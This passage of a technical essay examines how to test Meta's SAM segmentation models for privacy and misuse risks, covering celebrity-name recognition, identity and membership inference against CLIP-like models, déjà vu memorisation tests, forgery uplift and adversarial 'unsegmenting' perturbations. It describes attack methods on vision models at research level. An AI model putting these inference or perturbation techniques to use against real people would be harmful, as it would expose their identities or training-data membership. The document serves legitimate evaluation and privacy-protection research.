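| Keanu Reeves | 4.0 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 2.2 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is recall divided by precision. This gives the number of faces selected per grid if the named person appears exactly once in each. The result for Orlando Bloom supports that assumption. His recall was 100 per cent and his precision 11.1 per cent, or one in nine, as it would be if the tool selected all nine faces every time and he was always among them.

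### What guessing would score

Jankowski and colleagues compare their results with a random classifier. If the tool chose faces at random, its precision would be 11.1 per cent however many it chose, because one face in nine is the right one. Selecting every face would give the same precision, with a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 20 per cent. Madonna's score is almost identical to this, so her recall of 99.7 per cent is no evidence that the tool recognised her.

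Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because a first name usually reveals a person's sex. The paper doesn't work out what a tool would score if it could tell only men from women, but the design of the grid allows an estimate. Apart from the named person, there are 15 celebrities, and seven of them are of the same sex. If the researchers drew the other eight faces evenly from those 15, an average of 8 × 7/15, or 3.7, would share the named person's sex. A tool that selected every face of that sex would have a precision of

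1 / (1 + 3.7) ≈ 21 per cent

The baseline would have a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of about 35 per cent. Britney Spears's results are only slightly better, with a precision of 23.2 per cent and an F1 of 37.4 per cent. Several other names have a precision a few points above the baseline, including Jennifer Lopez (24.9 per cent) and Abdullah Gul (25.7 per cent). Only Burrell and Prince William clearly exceed it.

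The tool could get even those two scores without recognising an individual. Suppose it responds to a broader description, such as a middle-aged man in a suit, that fits the named person and three of the other 15 celebrities. An average of 1.6 of the other faces (8 × 3/15) would then match, and precision would be 1/2.6, or 38 per cent. If the description fitted four of the others, precision would be 32 per cent. Burrell's 34.3 per cent and Prince William's 32.5 per cent fall between these figures. The word "Prince" is also a description, and a detector could look for formal clothes without recognising William.

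The score for Keanu Reeves, by contrast, is oddly low. Picking 2.2 faces at random would find him in about 24 per cent of grids, but the tool found him in 9 per cent. When given his name, it must have been more likely to select other people's faces than his. A list of the faces it selected instead would show whether they had something in common.

The standard deviations help little in judging the smaller differences, because they show how much the scores changed when the researchers rearranged the faces, not how much they would change with other photographs. The researchers mention "multiple iterations" but don't give a number. If there were few grids, one or two of the 16 names would probably score well above the rest by luck.

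Better controls would be easy to add. If all nine faces were of the same sex and similar in age, hair and clothing, those cues would no longer help, and precision well above 11 per cent would be more convincing. Invented names would show how much the tool infers from the name alone. If "Prince Edmund" selected the same faces as "Prince William", the tool would be relying on the title. Some grids should also leave out the named person, because a tool that can recognise someone should select no face when that person is absent.

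### Which model read the name

In LangSAM, the detector GroundingDINO takes the name as input, and SAM receives only the resulting boxes. The researchers ignored boxes without a mask, so SAM could affect the result only by failing to return one. SAM also could not have learned names from its training data, SA-1B, because the masks in it have no labels. Meta also blurred the faces in the photographs it released.

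Jankowski and colleagues reply that they treat LangSAM as an end-to-end system. They argue that developers can easily exchange one text component for another, so testers should examine the combination that people will deploy. This is a good reason to run the test, because a company that installs LangSAM needs to know whether the whole tool can pick out a named person, whichever part is responsible.

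LangSAM's detector chooses the faces, so the result doesn't give good reason to attribute knowledge of them to SAM, as the paper's abstract does when it reports that "the model" has some undesired knowledge of celebrities' faces. As remedies, the researchers suggest filtering the training data or resetting the neurons that hold the information. Doing either to SAM would leave LangSAM's choice of faces unchanged, because the detector would still draw the same boxes.

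SAM 3's developer can't attribute the recognition of a named person to a separate detector, because the model reads text itself and a person's name can serve as a concept prompt. Carion and colleagues describe two ways names could have entered the training data. They took phrases from alt-text, the descriptions that website owners attach to pictures, which often name the people shown. They also drew concepts from a collection of 22.4 million entries based on Wikidata, a public database that covers many real people. This doesn't prove that SAM 3 learned anyone's face, but a tester shouldn't assume that it didn't.

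SAM 3 can follow an unnamed person through a video. If it also matched names to the right people, a user could enter someone's name and find them in the video.

### Matching a face to one name in a thousand

SAM 3's image encoder comes from Meta's Perception Encoder, which was trained to match pictures with text, much as OpenAI's CLIP was. CLIP is therefore a better guide than the original SAM to what SAM 3 might have learned. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when the caption belongs to the picture. If many pictures of an actor have captions with his name, CLIP may learn to connect the name with his face.

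*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) tested this with an identity inference attack, which is meant to determine whether the training data contained any photographs of a person along with that person's name. The attacker needs the person's name, some photographs of them and the ability to query the model, but not its weights.

For each person, the researchers used up to 30 photographs, a list of 1,000 possible names and 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. CLIP chose the best-matching name for every combination of photograph and template. For each template, the researchers took the name CLIP had chosen most often across the photographs. If this was the right name for at least one template, they concluded that the person was in the training data.

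Guessing is much less likely to succeed here than in the grid test. A random guess has a one in 1,000 chance of matching a photograph to the right name. If half the names were women's, knowing the person's sex would improve that only to one in 500. The researchers suggest including names from a similar cultural background, which would also make it harder to guess from appearance.

The results are best read as two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom the test identifies as being in it. The false-positive rate is the share of people not in the training data whom the test wrongly identifies as being in it.

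The better-controlled experiment used Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 2.8 million captioned images. The researchers added captioned photographs of 100 celebrities, kept another 100 celebrities out, and trained CLIP models from scratch. With 75 training photographs per person, the test had a true-positive rate above 95 per cent and a false-positive rate below 1.8 per cent. It identified about two people in three with ten photographs each, and 24.9 per cent with one photograph each on one of the models. The models' average accuracy was only about 14 to 21 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects, so a model can evidently learn a person's name without being good at recognising things in general.

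Hintersdorf and colleagues also tested public CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from the web. They limited the test to people whose names appeared in fewer than 300 captions. The true-positive rate was above 69 per cent and the false-positive rate was zero, but only eight people in the test were outside the training data. With so few people, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 31 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

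Accuracy alone would be a poor summary of the LAION experiment because 144 of the 152 people were in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues report an accuracy above 70 per cent, but a test that always answered "yes" would have scored 95 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 100 per cent. Readers therefore need the false-positive rate too.

The researchers also argue that false positives should be very rare because CLIP would have to guess the right name several times. They calculate the chance for two photographs as 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This assumes the guesses are independent, but they probably aren't, because if CLIP associates a stranger's face with a particular name in one photograph, it is likely to do the same in the next. The results for the 100 celebrities kept out of the Conceptual Captions experiment are better evidence than this calculation.

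The reliability of a positive result also depends on what share of the people tested are in the training data. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 are. At the rates from the Conceptual Captions experiment, the test correctly flags 95 of those 100 people and wrongly flags 1.8 per cent of the other 9,900, or 178 people. Only 95 of the 273 positive results, or 35 per cent, are correct. If 100 people in the data and 100 outside it were tested, about 98 per cent of the positive results would be correct.

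Hintersdorf and colleagues propose that people could use the attack to find out whether a company has trained on their photographs and then ask it to delete them. A positive result could justify an inquiry, but a negative one would offer little reassurance to someone with a single photograph in the data, since the test missed about three-quarters of such people. The test could also miss photographs whose captions didn't include the person's name.

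### Was this photograph in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a particular image was in a model's training set, rather than whether the model recognises a person. Membership can reveal private information even if the image stays secret. For example, if a hospital fine-tunes a segmentation model on scans from patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a patient's scan was used also learns the diagnosis.

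The simplest test uses the model's loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Loss is usually lower on images the model trained on, so the tester treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the image was in the training set. To test a segmentation model, the tester could prompt it with a click, compare its mask with the reference mask and flag the image if the error is below some threshold.

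Two invented tests, each run on 1,000 training images and 1,000 other images, show why the false-positive rate matters so much:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Training images flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Other images flagged | 50 | 1 |
| True-positive rate | 6% | 6% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 50.5% | 53% |
| Flagged images that are training images | 55% | 98% |

Test B identifies 60 training images almost with certainty, while test A can't confidently identify any. A tester who reports only accuracy would miss this difference, because both tests are barely more accurate than chance.

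A single loss threshold also fails to separate memorised images from easy ones. A white plate on a dark table is easy for any segmentation model to outline, whether or not the picture was in its training data. More advanced attacks therefore train similar "shadow models", some with the image and some without it, to estimate what loss to expect. Suppose the tested model has a loss of 0.1 on a photograph of a plate and 0.3 on a photograph of a crowd. If shadow models trained on neither picture average 0.1 on the plate and 0.8 on the crowd, the crowd photograph is more likely to have been in the training data, even though its loss is higher.

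Training shadow models for a model the size of SAM 3 takes a lot of compute. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) lists other limitations. A low loss only suggests that an image was in the training data, and these attacks sometimes work poorly on large models. They may also fail on models such as DINO, which learns by matching the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself and doesn't minimise an ordinary prediction error.

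The original SAM is also difficult to test because its reference masks came from an earlier version of the model. Its developers published the training images, so a tester has plenty of known training images, but would need that earlier version to make comparable masks for new photographs. Human annotators would outline the new photographs in a different style, and the test might detect that style instead of membership. Masks from the finished model would be worse, because SAM's output would match them perfectly and every new photograph would look like a training image.

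### The swan that isn't in the picture

A different approach is to show the model part of a training photograph and see whether it can supply the rest. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues named this the déjà vu test in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) and applied it to self-supervised models. These models learn from unlabelled images, often by producing similar embeddings for different crops of the same picture.

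In one example, the training photograph shows a black swan on a lake. The researchers gave the model a crop that contained only water and found that the crop's embedding was close to those of other pictures of black swans. The model may have learned a general pattern because most pictures of water in the dataset include black swans (correlation), or it may have stored the link between this particular patch of water and a swan (memorisation).

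To tell these apart, the researchers divided ImageNet into three sets that shared no pictures. They trained model A on one set and model B on another, and kept the third as a public collection with known labels. The test then has four steps:

1. Take a photograph from A's training set and cut out the largest piece of background that doesn't overlap a labelled object.
2. Have model A compute an embedding of that piece and find the most similar pictures in the public collection.
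3. Predict the missing object from those pictures' labels.
4. Repeat the prediction with model B, which never saw the photograph.

If only A is right, the likely explanation is that A memorised the photograph. If both are right, a general pattern was probably enough.

Suppose the researchers test 1,000 photographs. Both models get 100 of them right, only A gets another 150 right, only B gets another 50 right, and both get the remaining 700 wrong. A's accuracy is 25 per cent and B's is 15 per cent. B must have got its 50 right by luck, since it was not trained on them, and A probably had similar luck with some of its 150. Subtracting 50 from 150 gives a cautious estimate that A memorised about 100 photographs, or 10 per cent.

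These invented figures are close to the real ones for a method called VICReg after 1,000 passes through its training data. More than 15 per cent of the photographs fell into the "only A" group and fewer than 5 per cent into the "only B" group. Meehan and colleagues concluded that VICReg had memorised at least 10 per cent of its training set. Model A named the missing object correctly almost 95 per cent of the time on the 1 per cent of photographs where it was most confident. An attacker could therefore use the model's confidence to choose which images to target.

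The researchers also calculated a "déjà vu score", which is A's accuracy minus B's on the 20 per cent of photographs about which each model is most confident. Across five self-supervised methods and an ordinary classifier, the score ranged from 8.0 to 33.2 percentage points. VICReg and a similar method, Barlow Twins, scored highest. Only Byol, another self-supervised method, scored below the classifier's 8.9. Training without labels therefore doesn't always cause much memorisation.

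For VICReg, the score rose from under 10 to over 30 points as training went from 250 to 1,000 passes. The gap between accuracy on training and test images, a standard check for overfitting, hardly changed after the first 250 passes, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the increase.

Two details limit what these results imply for privacy. First, the attacker must already have part of the training photograph, and Meehan and colleagues accept that the exact pixels are harder to obtain than, say, the opening words of a text. Second, the highest scores came from the projector, a small extra network at the end of the model. People who reuse a self-supervised model often take the output of the main network before it, which usually revealed less about the training images, although the researchers could still partly reconstruct some of them from that output.

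The test also used a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, so it measures memory for objects. Meehan and colleagues warn that a model could learn to connect someone's face with an activity or a place in the same way, but they didn't test this.

### Recovering objects from a caption

Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) adapted the test to CLIP in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*. They started with the caption of a training picture, which seldom mentions everything in the picture. They used the model to find the pictures in a public collection that best matched the caption, then used an object detector to list what those pictures contained.

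For example, the caption might be "friends having dinner" and the original photograph might also show a dog, a lamp, a guitar and a clock. If the pictures that model A retrieves contain three of these four objects, its recall is 75 per cent. If model B, which never saw the photograph, retrieves pictures containing one of them, its recall is 25 per cent. A's higher recall suggests that it has retained details of the photograph that the caption doesn't mention.

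Over a whole dataset, the researchers count the training pictures on which A's recall is higher than B's, subtract those on which B's is higher, and divide by the total. Without memorisation, the result should be zero. For a CLIP model trained on 10 million pairs, it was 9.2 per cent. This is an average, and a few pictures were much more exposed than the rest, with a gap in recall between the models of more than 30 percentage points for the most strongly memorised.

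The best remedy was hiding some words of each caption during training. When the researchers hid 30 per cent of the words, the measure fell from 9.2 to 3.8 per cent, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 25.2 to 24.1 per cent. Hiding half the words lowered the measure to 1.9 per cent. Stopping training after a tenth of the usual passes reduced memorisation but didn't eliminate it, and made the model less accurate.

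The two studies had different results on whether larger datasets reduce memorisation. Jayaraman and colleagues found that memorisation fell as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs. In the earlier experiments on VICReg, the déjà vu score hardly changed between 100,000 and 500,000 images. Both results could be right, because the models and measures differ and the second range is much narrower. SAM 3's main set of training images contains 5.2 million, which is within the range of the CLIP experiment, but this doesn't imply a similar amount of memorisation.

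### Testing a model that someone else trained

Both versions of the déjà vu test need a second model trained on different data, which is impractical for an outsider who has only a finished model such as SAM 3. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the second model with a much simpler one that estimates only how well a background predicts the object.

One of their substitutes is a naive Bayes classifier, which works from a list of things found in the background. (The researchers made the lists with Grounded-SAM, another tool that combines a detector with SAM.) For an object t and background items o, it calculates

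P(t given the background) = P(t) × product of [ P(o given t) / P(o) ] over all items o

Suppose basketballs are the main object in one photograph in 1,000. A hoop appears in the background of half of those photographs but in 0.2 per cent of all photographs. If the crop shows a hoop, the probability of a basketball is 0.001 × 0.5/0.002, or 25 per cent. No other object is likely to score as high, so the classifier predicts a basketball. The same prediction from the tested model therefore doesn't count as memorisation, though it might if the crop showed only a wooden floor.

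The new test gave broadly similar overall results to the old one on models the researchers had trained themselves. They then applied the new test to the public versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO. All three had memorised less than versions trained on a subset of 300,000 images, which the researchers attribute to the public versions' larger training set. The DINO model tested is the 2021 original, so the result doesn't cover the much later DINOv3.

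The method is less reliable for individual photographs. Different ways of estimating what the background reveals agreed on only about 40 per cent of photographs, and the researchers warn that the simpler test can overestimate memorisation. The method can therefore help to compare two models, but it gives only weak evidence that a model has memorised a particular person's picture.

Results also depend on which measure the tester chooses. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compares the déjà vu test with another memorization score, SSLMem. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, have much higher déjà vu scores than other self-supervised models but lower SSLMem scores. The proposed explanation is that filling in gaps teaches a model strong general links between backgrounds and objects, and the déjà vu test wrongly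 counts some of these links as memorization.

This disagreement affects the original SAM directly, because its encoder was first trained as a masked autoencoder before Meta trained it to segment. A high déjà vu score for SAM would be hard to interpret without a second measure.

For CLIP, *Captured by Captions* (2025) proposes a measure called CLIPMem, which uses the model's embeddings instead of a list of objects. The paper criticises the déjà vu test for ignoring whatever isn't an object, such as the arrangement of a scene. The criticism is fair for photographs of people, where a pose or a room may be as revealing as a dog or a lamp. The paper also reports that reducing memorisation, as measured by CLIPMem, didn't make the model less useful, whereas hiding words from captions slightly reduced usefulness in the earlier work.

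### Repeating the tests on SAM 3

SAM 3's presence score would make the name test simpler than it was with LangSAM. A tester could enter 1,000 names for each photograph and record whether the right name gets the highest presence score. Testing one person with 30 photographs would take 30,000 prompts. Carion and colleagues report 30 milliseconds per image on an H200 chip, so this would take about 15 minutes, or less if the tester reuses the image embeddings.

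The hardest part would be finding people who were certainly not in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues looked for European actors unlikely to appear on English-language websites, but found ten of the 18 they checked named in LAION's captions, which left only eight. Volunteers who have never posted photographs of themselves would be a safer comparison group, and a hundred of them would give a far more useful false-positive rate than eight actors.

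SAM 3's training data includes 15 existing datasets from outside Meta, which may be useful for testing membership inference. When such a dataset has official training and test splits, the two usually contain similar images and annotations. If Meta trained only on the training split, a tester could treat its images as members and the test images as non-members. This would avoid the problem of mismatched masks that affects the original SAM. The tester would still need to look for duplicates, and some of the test images may have been in the encoder's earlier training data.

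The same images would allow a version of the déjà vu test. The tester would crop a piece of background from a training photograph of a dog, with no part of the dog visible, and enter the word "dog". The correct answer is that there is no dog. If the presence score is higher on average for crops from training photographs than for similar crops from test photographs, SAM 3 has probably retained something about the missing animals. Painting over the dog instead wouldn't work, because the painted shape would reveal the dog.

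Meta trained SAM 3 with many prompts for absent objects, so it has learned to give a low presence score when the named object isn't visible, even if its image embedding still contains a trace of that object. The tester should therefore also compare the embeddings with those of a public collection, as in the original déjà vu test.

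## Testing what accurate masks make easier to misuse

The tests described so far check whether a model fails or reveals private information. Misuse testing has to examine what people do with the mask, because even a perfect mask can be misused.

### Four uses of a mask

Many image forgeries rely on inpainting, in which software replaces part of a picture with new content. The mask marks the part to replace. *Inpaint Anything* (2023) connected the original SAM to inpainting programs so that users could remove an object, put something new in its place or change the background. These are ordinary edits, but forgers need them too. The project shows that the combination works, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used it for forgery.

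The evidence is firmer for sexualised images. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) surveyed six open-source programs that remove or change people's clothing in photographs. Two made their masks with SAM or a version of it, three used other segmentation software, and one used a hand-drawn mask. The survey mixes programs that advertise "nudification" with general clothes-changing tools and doesn't identify which is which. It shows that some software capable of this abuse uses SAM, but not how many images people made with it.

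SAM 3 can also follow people through a video. Meta promotes this feature, but a product description can't show whether anyone uses it to track people without their consent. The feature works only within one video, and recognising the same person on another camera is a separate task.

The use of SAM by armed forces to choose targets is still conjecture. A documented case is hard to find, though armed forces would have little reason to publish one. Some research sounds closer to military targeting than it is. Tran (2026), in *Exploring SAM Supervision for Fine-Grained UAV Target Segmentation under Data Scarcity*, used SAM 3 to label training images for smaller models. The abstract mentions no military purpose, and in computer vision a "target" is whatever the model has to find. AI Magazine's *Meta AI* mentions SAM alongside a challenge from DARPA, the US military's research agency, but that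 challenge involves finding casualties. *SAM2-Adapter* (2024) reports that the original SAM missed several camouflaged objects and that an adapted SAM 2 did much better, but its examples are animals.

Tran's method shows why military use would be hard to detect. If SAM 3 only labels the training images, the finished system contains a different model and no copy of SAM.

### Measuring what the model adds

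To measure how much the harm a program does depends on SAM, a tester has to compare the same task done with SAM, with older tools and with no segmentation software, and record how long each method takes, how much skill it needs and how often it succeeds. Finding SAM in the program isn't enough, because if the programmer could have switched to another segmentation model in an afternoon, removing SAM would change little.

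The task can be a harmless substitute, such as moving a consenting actor into a new background, or it can use computer-generated people. Qiwei and colleagues used 648 pictures of synthetic adults because they could not ethically run their test on real people. The tester would assign beginners and experienced editors to the tools at random, then ask judges who don't know which tool produced each picture whether it looks genuine.

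These invented results for beginners show why the older tools matter:

| | Mask drawn by hand | Older software | SAM 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per attempt | 30 | 8 | 1 |
| Successful attempts | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Minutes per success | 150 | 13.3 | 1.4 |
| Successes in eight hours | 3 | 36 | 336 |

The success rate is only slightly higher with SAM 3 than with the older software, but a beginner using SAM 3 produces nine times as many convincing pictures in a day, and about a hundred times as many as by drawing by hand. A tester who compared SAM 3 only with drawing by hand would greatly exaggerate what it adds.

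The tester also has to time the whole task. If masking takes eight minutes of a one-hour job, reducing it to one minute still leaves 53 minutes of work.

*Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025) made a small part of this comparison. It tested whether a small version of SAM 2.1 could outline visible watermarks so that someone could then erase them, and compared the masks with those from an older specialised program. It concluded that SAM was poorly suited to the job and described this as a good thing because it limits misuse. The experiment measured mask quality but not the time or skill needed, and it didn't cover SAM 3. No paper in this section makes the full comparison for SAM.

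### How much does free segmentation change?

People could cut objects out of pictures long before SAM, so segmentation may add little to what forgers could already do. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) includes Photoshop among the tools people use to make intimate images of others without consent. *COCO-Inpaint* (2025), a benchmark for detecting forgeries, created its forged pictures using random shapes and outlines from an existing dataset.

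Image generators seem to have made a bigger difference. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan, notes that older face-swap tools required substantial expertise, and that diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, greatly expanded this kind of abuse. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) identifies nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that let people without technical skills produce such images within minutes. Some newer editing tools can change a photograph from a single written sentence, so the user doesn't need to supply a mask.

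Free selection by phrase can make misuse easier and larger in scale, even if every step was possible before. Meta's *Segment Anything Model 3* says its video effects reduce a complex editing workflow "to just one tap". That would save honest and dishonest users the same work.

Scale matters most for video, which a person would otherwise have to watch. Dataconomy's *Meta drops SAM 3 and SAM 3D to turn text prompts into precise visual edits* (2025) reports that SAM 3 can handle over 100 objects at once. At about 30 milliseconds per frame, one H200 chip could search 33 frames a second, or one frame per second from each of 33 cameras, not counting the time needed to decode the video.

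The objection seems mostly right about a single forged photograph, because a determined forger will probably accept ten minutes of manual work. It is much less convincing for large video collections, where labour used to be the main obstacle. Both judgements are guesses until someone measures the difference.

### The "right to be unsegmented"

Some researchers want to use attacks on SAM to protect people. The owner of a picture perturbs it before publishing, so that SAM fails when someone else tries to cut out an object. Lu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, call this "the right to be unsegmented". Their method, UAD, was later compared with other attacks in the tests on SAM 2 and SAM 3, but their own results are for the original SAM and are now historical.

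The owner doesn't know which model or prompt a thief will use, so UAD attacks the image encoder. It makes the picture's embedding resemble that of a distorted version of the same picture. Lu and colleagues found that merely pushing the embedding away from its original value works poorly on other models, perhaps because those models treat the change as noise.

The first stage creates the distorted version. It gives every pixel an arrow that says where to move. A pixel at position (10, 20) with the arrow (3, −2) moves to (13, 18). UAD adjusts the arrows to minimise a weighted sum:

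loss = structural similarity + unevenness of the arrows + distance from what the perturbation can reach

The first term favours shapes that differ from the original. The second keeps neighbouring pixels together, so pieces of the picture still look natural. To compute the third, UAD runs four steps of a trial attack after each adjustment to estimate how closely a perturbation within the budget could imitate the distorted picture. The search tended to get stuck with a single set of arrows, so UAD combines patches from several distortions.

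The owner never publishes the distorted picture. In the second stage, UAD changes the original photograph in 40 steps, with a budget of 8/255, to minimise

loss = similarity to the original − similarity to the distorted picture

Both similarities compare embeddings, and the loss is the first minus the second. In a hypothetical example, they start at 1.0 and 0.3, so the loss is 0.7. If the perturbation changes them to 0.5 and 0.6, the loss falls to −0.1. SAM then tends to outline shapes from the distorted picture, although a person still sees the original.

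Lu and colleagues tested UAD on 1,000 photographs from SA-1B with 98,875 masks, using random clicks and boxes of different sizes. They computed every perturbation on the smallest SAM.

| Model used to cut out objects | mIoU, % | Masks with IoU below 50% | Masks with IoU below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, smallest | 51.5 | 43.9% | 20.8% |
| SAM, middle | 66.1 | 26.4% | 12.3% |
| SAM, largest | 69.0 | 23.4% | 10.2% |
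| FastSAM | 28.8 | 70.0% | 59.6% |

UAD beat all six rival attacks on every model, and the best rival left the largest SAM at 72.9 per cent. But UAD offers weak protection, because about 77 per cent of the largest SAM's masks still had an IoU of at least 50 per cent with the annotation.

The thief can also try again. If each click failed 23.4 per cent of the time, independently of the others, three clicks would all fail only 1.3 per cent of the time. Failures on the same object are probably related, so the real figure would be higher, but the average failure rate for a single click still overstates the protection.

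The paper gives no scores for the unperturbed photographs, so some of these failures may be the models' ordinary mistakes. This matters most for FastSAM. Lu and colleagues suspect that it is fragile because its developers trained it on only 2 per cent of SA-1B. But it scored 38 per cent under even the weakest attack, so it may have scored badly without any attack.

Even an owner who correctly guesses the thief's model gets limited protection. When Lu and colleagues computed the perturbations on the largest SAM, that model's mIoU was still 63.3 per cent. They also found that the protection did not transfer to SEEM, a promptable model on which Croce and Hein's universal perturbation had also had little effect. Because a thief can use whichever model works best, the owner needs protection that works against all of them.

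### A blank canvas that reveals edits

*Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (Song, Luo and Wan, 2025) describes a perturbation with a more modest aim. It is meant to show which part of a photograph a forger changed, but it doesn't stop the forger from changing it.

The owner perturbs the photograph until SAM gives nearly the same score everywhere and finds no objects. If someone later replaces part of it, the new pixels lack the perturbation, and SAM should notice them as it would a chalk mark on an empty board. For example, the protected photograph might score about −15 throughout, while an edited patch scores 5. (The paper gives the target as 15 and calls this typical of background, but SAM's background scores are negative, so it presumably means −15.)

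SAM could still detect edges and textures after simple attacks, so Song and colleagues concentrate the perturbation on fine detail and try to preserve the broad structure that people notice. Their method uses a single click in the corner of the image and a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice that of UAD.

The F1 score, which for masks is the same as the Dice score, measures how well SAM outlined the edited area. It ranged from 0.954 to 0.973 across five AI editing methods. EditGuard, which hides information in the photograph in advance, did about equally well, scoring between 0.965 and 0.968. Detectors that only examine the picture afterwards mostly scored below 0.7. On six older collections of forgeries, the blank canvas scored only 0.31 to 0.81, and the paper doesn't explain the large difference.

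The scores for one control, photographs without the perturbation, also look wrong. The paper reports an F1 of 0.352 and an IoU of 0.378, but F1 can't be lower than IoU for the same masks. Either the figures contain an error or the researchers calculated the two scores differently.

False alarms need a separate test. The method's automatic threshold divides SAM's scores into two groups, and may do so even when nobody has edited the photograph. The main results measure how accurately the method outlines edits, but not how often it reports an edit in an untouched photograph. This false alarm rate matters as much as the F1 score to a newspaper deciding whether to trust a photograph.

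### After the photograph is published

Once someone has copied a photograph, its owner can't update the perturbation in the copy, and the thief can keep that copy until a better model appears. UAD still worked on SAM 3 when Zhou and colleagues trained it on that model, so owners could protect new photographs this way, but not copies already made of photographs they published in 2024.

The perturbation also has to survive ordinary handling. Lu and colleagues report no tests of compression, resizing or cleaning. Song and colleagues report that "random" degradation lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.945, but their main results don't distinguish between types or strengths of degradation.

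More evidence comes from the neighbouring field of protecting photographs against AI editors. Current editors shrink large photographs before processing them. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, measured how much a perturbation computed at full size changed the editor's output. On their scale, where higher means more disruption, the effect was 0.157 without resizing, 0.077 when the photograph was shrunk to half its width and height, and 0.044 at a third.

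The researchers explain that if a perturbation is spread evenly across all levels of detail, shrinking the picture by a factor of s leaves only about 1/s² of its energy. SAM also shrinks photographs, reducing one that is 4,000 pixels wide to 1,024 pixels. That is a factor of 3.9, which would leave about 7 per cent of the perturbation's energy. An owner can protect a photograph better by designing the perturbation to survive resizing. The researchers' method strengthens the perturbation at whichever image size it is currently weakest. On one family of editors, its worst-case disruption was more than double that of the best competing published method.

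The evidence on compression and cleaning is mixed:

- *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) tested protections meant to stop a generator from learning someone's face. After JPEG compression, an unprotected photograph scored 0.420 (lower is better) and one with PhotoGuard, an early protection, scored 0.408. The paper's own method still scored 0.123. But two cleaning methods that regenerate the picture with a large image model removed most of the protection from every method.
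- *BlurGuard* (2025) found that PhotoGuard kept part of its effect after added noise and upscaling. Its disruption score fell from 0.61 to 0.48.
- *DIA* (2025) reports only minor losses for its own method after compression, cropping and resizing.

Newer protections can apparently survive routine processing, but deliberate cleaning by a thief is much harder to withstand. None of these three papers tested protection against SAM, so UAD and the blank canvas need their own trials. Cleaning might affect the blank canvas differently. If it removed the perturbation everywhere, SAM could segment the whole scene again, and a checker would know that the photograph had been changed but not where.

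A test should also measure the harm that the protection is meant to prevent. Qiwei and colleagues scored four protections from 0 to 1 by how well they prevented sexualised edits. The best scored 0.951 when the attacker edited exactly the region the defender had expected, but as low as 0.283 when the regions differed. Unprotected photographs scored 0.489 in the exact-match test, because the editor sometimes failed anyway, and two protections scored lower than that, at 0.328 and 0.420. Common measures of pixel difference were almost unrelated to whether the abuse had succeeded.

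Low IoU could be just as misleading for UAD, because a thief may be able to fix a rough mask by hand in a minute.

### When robustness defeats protection

UAD can protect photographs only because SAM has a weakness. An attacker could use the same weakness to hide a pedestrian from a car, so fixing it would make the car safer but leave the photographs unprotected.

Robust SAM shows the conflict on a small scale. It outlined objects in attacked photographs better than the original SAM did, though still poorly. Researchers made those perturbations to test the model, but photographers using them to protect their work would have lost part of that protection. Lu and colleagues did not test a hardened model, and the main results of Song and colleagues don't include such a test either.

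SAM's weights and UAD's code are public, so a thief with enough computing power could train a private copy of SAM to resist the perturbation, without waiting for Meta to harden the model.

This problem affects the blank canvas less because the person checking the photograph chooses the model. A hardened SAM would detect ordinary objects in the protected picture and might mark them all as edits, but the checker can keep using the original 2023 weights. But the forger also has those weights and could try to perturb the edited area until it looks blank too. The main results don't include such an adaptive attack.

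If developers have to choose, robustness looks more worthwhile. It would help everyone who relies on the model, whereas UAD already fails on most masks from the largest SAM and would also have to work on every later model. Lu and colleagues mention an alternative that doesn't depend on a flaw, in which publishers agree not to let their models segment pictures that carry a protection mark. They acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce, and it wouldn't affect model copies people have already downloaded.

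## What the releasing developer tests, discloses and forbids

Developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Meta therefore has to deal with most of the risks by the time of release, when it chooses the training images, tests the model, decides which results to publish and writes the licence. Its approach changed a good deal between SAM and SAM 3:

| | SAM (2023) | SAM 2 (2024) | SAM 3 (2025) |
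|---|---|---|---|
| Main training material | Licensed photographs | Crowdworkers' videos, an internal video set and SA-1B | Mostly web-scraped images, plus existing datasets |
| Fairness test | People and clothing | People in video | None in the model card |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | SAM License |
| Access to the weights | Open download | Open download | After sharing contact details |

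Meta now publishes fewer tests that concern people, but it forbids more uses.

### Blurred faces and a fairness test

Mintun and colleagues licensed the photographs in SA-1B from a company that works directly with photographers. They blurred faces and number plates in the released copies, and the company did not allow them to publish the captions. Blurring makes it harder for someone who downloads the dataset to identify the people in it, though a tattoo or a house front may still reveal who they are. The description of the blurring covers only the released images, so it is unclear whether SAM was trained on the blurred copies or the originals. Either way, the blurring doesn't stop SAM from outlining a face in a new photograph.

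The researchers also used the captions to estimate where the photographs came from. Africa supplied 2.8 per cent of them and low-income countries 0.9 per cent. SAM found a similar number of masks per photograph in every region, but that doesn't show whether the masks were equally accurate.

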